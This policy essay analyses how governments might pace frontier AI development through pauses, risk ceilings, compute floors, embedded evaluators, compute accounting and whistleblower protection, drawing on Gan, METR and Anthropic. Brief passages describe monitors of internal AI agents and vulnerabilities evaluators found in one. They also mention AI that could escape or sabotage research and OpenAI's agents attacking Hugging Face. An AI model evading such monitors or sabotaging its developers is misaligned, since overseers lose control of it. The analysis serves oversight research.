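Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a government to keep two promises. The first is that the hazard from all frontier companies together will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake.

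Without any safety knowledge, the most capable AI in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so people would lose control of it after about eleven days on average. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its compute to safety, because research has diminishing returns. Twenty times the usual compute makes research only 2.7 times as fast. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months to bring the hazard down to the ceiling.

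The company has 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), the company couldn't learn enough in time. No rule could then keep both the danger and the delay within the promised limits, so the government would have to accept more of one or the other.

This minimum is generous, because a company that spends all its compute on safety can't develop anything. Gan therefore also looks for a workable policy. In the *learn-first* policy, the company spends 12 months on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Because of the overhang from that year, it needs only an eighth of its compute to keep up the original pace and can keep using the rest for safety.

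This policy keeps both promises as long as the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. The chance of catastrophe is 2% at the assumed productivity and 8% at 0.69 times that value, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. If anything, the comparison between 8% and 75% understates the benefit, because full speed would be more dangerous if safety research were less productive. If the true value is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed one, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

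Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, and the total loss is this small only because AI services are worth so much more afterward. A company could hardly survive those 30 months without government money.

If the government can be confident that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version is enough. The company would learn for seven and a half months and then serve customers with about 39% of its compute. Customers would lose 4% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. Better evidence about safety research is therefore very valuable, because the government could make the same promises while customers lose much less.

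### An early safety pause

Under a gentler policy, the company moves only its capability research compute to safety for 12 months, leaving customers their usual share, and then resumes development at the original pace. Pausing at the very start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start reduces it further.

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that researchers learn little from weak AI. Gan tests a similar idea by assuming that safety research triples in productivity as AI improves. This assumption alone doesn't change the best time to pause. If half of what researchers learn early on also stops applying to the most capable systems, the best time moves to the tenth month. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% with an immediate pause to 27%. So in this scenario, a government unsure when to pause loses little by pausing early.

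After the early pause ends, however, the hazard still rises above the monthly ceiling of 0.0492. The pause would have to last over 17 months to prevent that. A company could also obey the ceiling and still create a high total risk. If it stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the cumulative hazard would reach 1.48, which means a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than at full speed. A government that cares about the total risk should therefore limit the cumulative hazard as well as the monthly hazard.

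### If the starting risk is lower

Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites Samotsvety, a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10%. With starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, Gan's two thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because Gan also tightened the ceiling in proportion, down to 0.0018 a month for a starting risk of 5%. The most capable AI's risk is still 57 times the ceiling, and researchers need just as long to fix it. The original ceiling would be much easier to meet, but Gan doesn't study that case.

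The benefit of a delay depends on the starting risk. A policy that removes four fifths of the danger lowers the risk by 60 percentage points if it starts at 75%, but by only 4 if it starts at 5%. Customers lose the same amount in both cases. People who disagree about the starting risk can therefore agree with all of Gan's calculations and still disagree about whether a year's delay is worthwhile.

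A slower takeoff helps by giving researchers more time. If full-speed development takes 36 months, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59. But under the learn-first policy, customers then get nothing for four years, so they lose 43% of the five-year value.

### Fixed danger or fixed dates

A risk ceiling limits the danger per month, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A fixed speed rule, such as compute floors or a research-model lag, fixes the dates and lets the danger vary. Gan compares this to the economic choice between controlling a price and controlling a quantity, where surprises change whichever one the government doesn't control.

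The delay can be much longer than expected. Gan models a company that keeps developing until it reaches the ceiling and then slows down just enough to stay there. If safety research is as productive as assumed, this causes a year's delay. At half the productivity the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52 months. A government worried about a foreign rival would probably give up the ceiling long before then. Under compute floors, the delay would be a year in every case, but the government wouldn't know how much safety it was gaining.

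The table shows how each rule changes the 75% chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. Gan set every rule to cause a maximum delay of 12 months. In the main scenario, the research-model lag must be 21 months to cause that delay, much longer than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested.

| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research speeds up as compute grows |
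|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −15.3 | −70.9 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −67.8 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −16.6 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | −73.7 |
| Research-model lag | −6.8 | +12.1 | −36.0 |

Compute floors and the safety pause do well because they put a lot of compute into safety early. Most of the delay from the ceiling and the lag comes late, when the AI in use is already very dangerous. If safety research is weak, the company spends many months using a dangerous system without learning much. When safety research produces nothing, floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and the lag by 17.

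The ceiling's poor result comes mostly from how the company complies. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 64.5% if the company slows down only when it reaches the limit, but 2% under the learn-first policy, which obeys the same ceiling with the same delay. A company would probably prefer to slow down late, because it can keep serving customers and loses no time at first. A government that adopts a risk ceiling might therefore also want to set a minimum share for safety research.

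The lag and the ceiling reduce risk much more if the danger continues after AI passes the top experts. If the most capable AI stays as dangerous as it was at that point, and becomes safer only as research continues, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe by 52 percentage points and the lag by 30. Safety knowledge that arrives late still reduces the risk in later years. This assumption strongly affects the choice between rules, and it seems at least as plausible as the one Gan starts with.

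### When overhang reverses the benefit

In Gan's basic calculation, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research produces nothing, because of the overhang that builds up during the pause. The company spends the year with a fairly harmless AI, which adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard. It then rushes through the more dangerous levels and spends less time at each, which subtracts 0.20.

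This works only for an early pause. From about month 13 on, the AI the company has during the pause is so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than the faster catch-up removes.

A pause also works only if rushing afterwards isn't dangerous in itself. Gan assumes that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. Suppose a company would have needed eight months to cross some range of capability, but needs only four after a pause. The step hazard per month doubles but lasts half as long, so the total is unchanged. If the hazard grew with the square of the speed, it would be four times as high for half as long, and the total would double. More generally, according to the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, going faster adds to the danger of the transition if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

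In Gan's example where safety research is useless, the pause stops helping if the faster catch-up raises the total step hazard by about a quarter. That could easily happen, because a company that develops twice as fast has half as long to test each new system and may use one to build the next before noticing a problem in it.

When safety research is productive, a pause has a larger benefit, so it takes more overhang to outweigh it. The government can also prevent the rush after a pause by making the company resume at its old pace, as in the early safety pause above, but only if it stays in control once the pause ends. Overhang is therefore most dangerous when a pause collapses, for instance if a rival pulls out of an agreement or a court strikes down the law. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement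 ends.

All these figures assume that companies keep buying chips at the same rate whatever the rules. If a long pause made them buy fewer, the overhang would be smaller, and policies that rely on plentiful compute after the pause would cost more.

### Who should give up the compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two ways to get more compute for safety, taking it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research preserves customers' current service but delays their access to better AI, so Gan measures both options by the value of the services that customers lose.

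Taking compute for safety from capability research removes about 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability. But it also delays the point when the company finishes that research and can give the compute to customers. If customers would then get more than 63.5% of all compute, taking the safety compute from them now sacrifices less. If they would get less than that, some of it should come from research. Companies may never finish their capability research, however. Customers would then gain little compute from faster research, which favours slowing it.

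The main comparison allows customers to lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the company raises safety research from 5% to nearly 15% of compute and takes all the extra compute from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the company instead starts with over a third of its compute on safety and returns to 5% halfway through. Customers lose less when compute is taken early, because AI isn't yet very useful to them, and safety knowledge gained early lowers the risk from then on. The same approach reduces starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5% to about 14%, 5% and 3%.

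Under this policy, every level of AI capability still arrives on its original date. Letting the company cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further point. So by the AI Futures Project's numbers, a rule on how companies use their compute could remove a good part of the danger, though not most of it, without slowing AI. If customers are allowed to lose more, slowing capability research becomes the better way to free up compute, because each further unit taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

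The answer also depends on how much of their compute companies use for capability research. Gan assumes half. If the share is above 64%, the loss from slowing research is small enough that research should give up some of the compute, whatever happens to customers later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was for paying customers. The remaining 73% or more covers free users and the company's own internal use as well as research, so the research share could be above or below 64%. In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research takes 64% of compute, which is almost exactly at the threshold.

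How much customers value extra AI matters just as much. Gan assumes that the value customers get grows with the square root of the amount of AI they use. If it levels off faster than that, research should bear the burden, and if it levels off more slowly, customers should. Nobody knows which is right over several years, so the 63.5% is better read as an illustration than as a target for a law.

A regulator doesn't need to know exactly how safety research works to choose a reasonable split. Gan tested fixed splits under 13 versions of how safety research works. In the ten where safety work doesn't also improve capabilities, not knowing which version is right adds less than 0.3 percentage points of risk. In the other three, it can add up to about 6 points, because the regulator could have required more safety work than it did. This gives the government another reason to find out how much safety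 research speeds up AI development.

### Waiting to learn how dangerous AI is

In Gan's work, time is valuable because researchers use it to make AI safer. A government might also wait because it doesn't yet know whether the technology is dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might cause a disaster. If it does, some industries won't be able to go back to the old technology. As the years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. An industry should switch only when

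extra output per year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × lasting loss

where *μ* is the chance that the technology is the dangerous kind, *λ* is how often the disaster would be expected per year if so, and *η* is the chance that the industry would be stuck with it. In their example these are 20%, one in twenty and one half. At the start, an industry should therefore adopt the technology only if the yearly gain is more than half a percent of what it might permanently lose.

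The best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology spreads more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Waiting also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

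These figures are of little use for deciding how long to delay a training run. Acemoglu and Lensman study the use of AI across the economy, not its development, and they assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however little they use the technology. They acknowledge that early use could teach people more, or add to the risk. Their result still counts against a common argument for speed, that every delay means losing enormous benefits. If the possible damage grows along with the benefits, larger benefits can be a reason to go more slowly.

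In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which they can't undo, and by waiting, which delays the gains. A company decides how fast to scale up. It may know more than the government, and it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success.

The rule that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have scaled the technology by each date. The government revises the cap as it learns more. Below the cap, the company pays no tax or penalty and chooses its own speed. A company with these incentives is always tempted to go too fast, so if it goes slower than the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and the government should let it. The cap is also the only such rule that the government would never have a reason to abandon later. This matters for AI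 because a company that expects the government to give in may wait for that to happen.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the result also holds if a delay gives people time to make the technology safer, which is Gan's case. Their work supports speed limits as a type of rule and suggests that limits that respond to evidence are better than fixed ones, such as a lag that always lasts nine months. But it doesn't establish how high the limit should be. To set it, the government has to work out the best speed from its own information, which requires some idea of how productive safety research is.

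### Stopping for good, and stopping late

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that even if a short delay can lower the risk, a permanent stop would not necessarily lower it further. If dangerous technology already exists, the state hazard continues for as long as people live with that technology, although many economists have assumed that standing still is perfectly safe. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe each month adds up to a 70% chance over a century. Growth can reduce the danger because new technology can provide solutions and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

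That is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker one against a temporary pause in one field, during which research on medicine, computer security and AI safety can continue. Whether it is a good argument against a permanent ban on more capable AI depends on how dangerous today's AI is, and on whether people could deal with the other dangers without more capable AI.

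Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favors a pace much closer to full speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. He argues that people might rationally accept even a high chance of catastrophe, because everyone alive today will otherwise die eventually and superintelligence might prevent that. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had also found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but warned that selfish decision-makers would accept more risk.

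Bostrom's result depends on whose interests count. He considers only people alive now, and the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains that he set aside which timing would minimise existential risk. For someone who also cares about future generations, a catastrophe would be much worse and there would be much less to gain from hurrying, so they would accept a far longer delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

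For many of the values he tried, Bostrom found it best to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In Gan's scenario, it is better to pause at the beginning, and pausing in the last two months makes things worse. The difference comes partly from how dangerous it is to keep a very capable AI before releasing it to the public. A late pause is attractive if the developer can contain the AI, because researchers can then study the system they are worried about. But the pause has to come earlier if the AI can escape or sabotage their work from inside the company.

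## Auditors inside companies and the measurement of progress

A government can't time a pause, or any other limit, unless it knows how capable companies' internal models are, and released models are a poor guide to that. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that, judging by Anthropic's public models alone, progress could have jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders know that only because Anthropic let evaluators see them.

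Most of the rules proposed so far need this kind of access. A rule requiring permission before internal use works only if officials learn that a new model exists. Enforcing a research-model lag requires checking which model wrote the training code, and enforcing a compute floor requires counting the chips in each use. Companies can report all of this themselves, but outsiders can't verify the reports without seeing the records.

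### How embedded evaluators work

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In Amodei's September plan, evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. A tester who receives only a finished model can't see what went wrong during training.

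At present, each company chooses which outside evaluators to let in. Under the conditions in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

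METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the best example of what evaluators can read. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training data, forecasts for a future model and a private version of its August risk report, but it could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

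METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports the conclusion.

Under the current arrangement, an evaluator who objects can only publish the objection, and the company can carry on training. Under the law that Amodei outlined in November, the government could block a model, so an evaluator's warning would at least reach someone with the power to act on it.

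### What Anthropic has done since September

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. The White House accord also calls for its signatories to have outside auditors, but doesn't require this much access.

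METR began assessing research speed on 12 August, a month before Amodei's commitment, so the assessment is better evidence of what Anthropic was already willing to allow than of what the commitment changed. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, a small team for a company whose own employees disagreed about how much AI was speeding them up.

Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI has since said that it fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Testing a finished model would not have found these problems, because they were in the company's monitoring.

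### Karpf's objection

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Karpf (2026) thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and banks face severe fines if they ignore their supervisors, which the comparison leaves out. Karpf expects that without that threat the AI industry will capture its monitors, and thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

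Karpf's second argument is that the pay gap gives evaluators a conflict of interest. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits in the same office, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to annoy a future employer in the meantime. METR disclosed a similar case, in which a member of its assessment team had been in talks with Anthropic about a role and had received an offer. The person declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

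Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of these people from auditing Anthropic.

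Amodei's proposals address part of this. In September he called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he made embedded evaluators one of the five principles for a new law. If access were a legal duty, a company couldn't expel its evaluators after a bad report. Nor could it cancel a check of its compute halfway through, as long as the law specified what evaluators may see and punished refusals.

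A legal duty wouldn't settle who chooses the evaluators or how much they earn. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, appoints its own examiners and pays them from fees charged to the banks. An AI agency could do the same, and could make evaluators wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed. With only about five frontier companies to cover, even very generous salaries would be a minor expense.

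METR's record gives only limited support to Karpf's prediction of capture. METR has twice publicly criticised how Anthropic presented the risks of automated research, but it has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A law that guaranteed access would remove that pressure, so Karpf's argument is a good reason to pass such a law but a weaker reason to reject evaluators until then.

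Adding evaluators also gives attackers more places to steal a company's secrets from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. METR is a more attractive target now that it sees confidential training data.

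### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In February Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Much of its evidence came from a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to establish much about risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

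The August risk report had a different weakness. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

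A company can mislead people without lying by choosing the accurate sentence that sounds least alarming, and only someone who has seen the underlying figures will notice.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based partly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The METR team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

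METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes other companies' models, and it offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR found no shortage of compute or data that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the evidence about such bottlenecks, along with other material. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this might change soon.

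Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions, saying the details could help rivals. People who want slower development should take this argument seriously, since publishing the methods that doubled one company's pace might well let other companies double theirs.

Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much as possible in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should produce new evidence and let outside scientists interpret it. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra works at METR, which has an obvious interest in this view of its role. One compromise is to show the redacted evidence to officials who can keep it secret. Mowshowitz suggests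 that Congress subpoena the full report, a proposal he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

### Why staff feel twelve times faster

In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system in October, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In its earlier experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing it made them faster.

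Even so, a twelvefold speed-up for individuals could be consistent with a twofold speed-up for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,

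speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(work × experiment compute)

With no extra compute for experiments, doubling the speed therefore takes 2² = 4 times as much work, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that researchers would now need a speed-up of about 10 times. This is a very simple model with uncertain inputs, but it shows why a regulator shouldn't put staff surveys and measures of overall progress on the same scale.

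### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as evidence that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

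A threshold that includes expectations gives earlier warning than one that requires proof. But it also leaves the timing partly to the company's own forecasters, who could delay the date by lowering their forecasts slightly.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best score across all companies began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's baseline falls almost entirely after that change. Compared with 2022 and 2023, today's doubling might look more like a quadrupling, though the two estimates cover different sets of models. A law that refers to "twice the normal rate" would have to specify which years count as normal.

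### The Epoch index as a legal yardstick

Because the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks, a company can't raise a model's score much by training it for one of them. The index also lets officials compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. These are good reasons to use it to adjust compute floors, as the AI Futures Project has suggested.

The index is less reliable as a measure of how close AI is to doing research alone. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easy to train in these fields because computers can check the answers automatically. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that it had too little early data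 to be sure. A regulator who relied on the index might tighten the rules because models had become better at mathematics, or miss a change in their ability to plan research.

Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models answer nearly every question correctly, because scores then have almost no room to rise. Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly have this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Somebody would have to keep writing harder questions, and with each replacement companies could argue that the new index wasn't comparable with the old one.

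### Pretraining loss

A more basic measure is pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A company could test each new model on the same unpublished text, such as its own code, and report how fast the loss falls from one model to the next.

Loss has no maximum score that models can reach and stay at for years, and it doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. But nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into useful abilities, so if loss began to fall seven times as fast, those abilities wouldn't necessarily grow seven times as fast. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. If some of that text, or a close copy, got into the training data, the model would predict it well without being more capable in general. An auditor would need to choose the text, keep it secret and use it for every model.

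Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything a company does to a model after pretraining. The 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI reported roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Companies improve these models with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts. A regulator who watched only pretraining loss might have missed the acceleration.

### How much research AI does

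Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, proposed three measures that outside evaluators could monitor. The first is the share of AI research that AI does.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy. By August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task while a person gave high-level instructions and supervised. None of the work was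 fully autonomous.

A small improvement can cause a rise this striking if many tasks were just below the threshold. Anthropic's own model also did the grading, so any bias in how Claude applies the label "leading" directly affects the result. If a law set a limit of 50%, for instance, researchers could give slightly more detailed instructions, and some tasks would drop a level even though AI was doing as much of the work as before. Counting tasks can also hide which ones matter most. For example, deciding what to research next takes up little of the working day but may determine the value of everything else.

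The second measure is how well the company oversees its agents. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at the same time in August. They made more than a billion decisions in a month, and a live monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of them, or over 20,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a human reviewer.

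A low rate of blocked actions can mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot of misbehaviour. A company could lower the rate just by making the monitor less strict. Evaluators would learn more by planting known examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitor catches.

### Accounting for compute

The third measure is the division of compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can start by multiplying the number of chips by the hours in a week. A company with a million chips has 168 million chip-hours to account for each week. If its records cover only 160 million, almost 5% are missing. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, capability research would get at most 5% of compute, so a company that secretly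 used the missing hours for it could do nearly twice the permitted amount. Some of the missing hours will be breakdowns and idle time, which the auditor also has to check.

The harder task is to establish what the chips were doing:

| Distinction | Useful evidence | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Training or inference | Patterns of data traffic between chips, job records | Reinforcement learning mixes the two, because a model produces many attempts and then learns from them |
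| Customers or internal use | Bills, customer accounts, samples of traffic | Free users, and related companies that pose as customers |
| Old or new model doing research | Logs of which model handled each task | A new model can produce data that an older one then uses |
| Safety or capability research | Research plans, code, interviews | The same experiment can serve both purposes |

Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. No comparable signal distinguishes safety research from capability research, because both may use the same code on the same chips. An auditor therefore has to ask researchers what an experiment is for, and those who want money from the safety budget have a reason to call their work safety research.

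Anthropic's own figures show how easily such accounts can confuse people. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. Reports also give a figure of 12%, but they disagree about what it measures. Yang Chen's Chinese report, the one that counted the agents, describes it as the share of compute in AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. A reporting law would need definitions that rule out one of these readings.

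Research is only part of what a company uses its chips for, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must have been below 6%, far from the 25% that the AI Futures Project would eventually require. Anthropic argues that this share understates its effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. That is plausible, but a company that was neglecting safety would have reason to make the same argument. Counting staff as well as chips would help to settle the question. A company could also easily prepare for a measurement that covers only one week, especially since Anthropic describes its compute as one pool that it can move between uses. Auditors would need continuous records that cover rented chips and data centres abroad, and monitoring across borders is a separate problem.

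### Penalties for false reports

A reporting duty works only if the expected penalty for lying exceeds the gain. If a company could make $500 million by hiding some of its research compute, and inspectors would catch it one time in four, a fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection to four in five, a fine of just over $625 million would be enough. Better access therefore makes smaller fines effective, which matters because courts may hesitate to impose very large ones.

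California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter the lie in either version of the example. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, which would deter the lie if evaluators were inside the company but not if inspectors caught only one lie in four.

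Penalties for false statements would not have changed Anthropic's August report, because "not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible reading of the evidence. A law could address this by requiring companies to publish their central estimate and its range, and allowing evaluators to publish their own estimates alongside it.

Listed companies have another reason to be careful about what they say, because investors can sue over materially false statements in the documents for a share offering. But securities law protects people who lose money on the shares. A company might therefore be sued for exaggerating the speed of its research yet avoid a lawsuit for understating the danger to everybody else.

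### Protection for whistleblowers

Evaluators can't read everything, and a company that wanted to mislead them would know which records they usually check. Its own engineers are harder to mislead, since relabelling a large amount of capability research as safety work would probably involve dozens of people, any of whom could report it if they felt safe doing so.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if those staff report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The definition of covered staff is narrow and may exclude an engineer who schedules jobs on the company's chips, who might be the first to notice false accounts of the company's compute use. Embedded evaluators who work for an outside organisation are probably not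 covered either. A law should let them take redacted evidence to a regulator without breaking their confidentiality agreements with the company.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people with so much to lose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. If California paid the top rate on its maximum fine of $1 million, a whistleblower would receive $300,000 for a violation, less than the $400,000 a year that Karpf saw in Anthropic's advertisements for entry-level staff.

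## Competition between companies and between countries

Evaluators and whistleblowers make it harder to cheat on limits to the speed of AI development, but competition still gives companies and countries a reason to try. A company that slows down may lose customers to rivals that don't, and governments have similar worries about falling behind rival countries.

### Why one company may not slow down alone

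Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth $100 billion. If both slow down, they split the market, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves them both with nothing. If both race, they still split it, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 40%. If only one races, the chance is 25%, and that company gets 80% of the market. The table shows what each can expect to earn, in billions of dollars.

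| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 60 |
| **A races** | A 60, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

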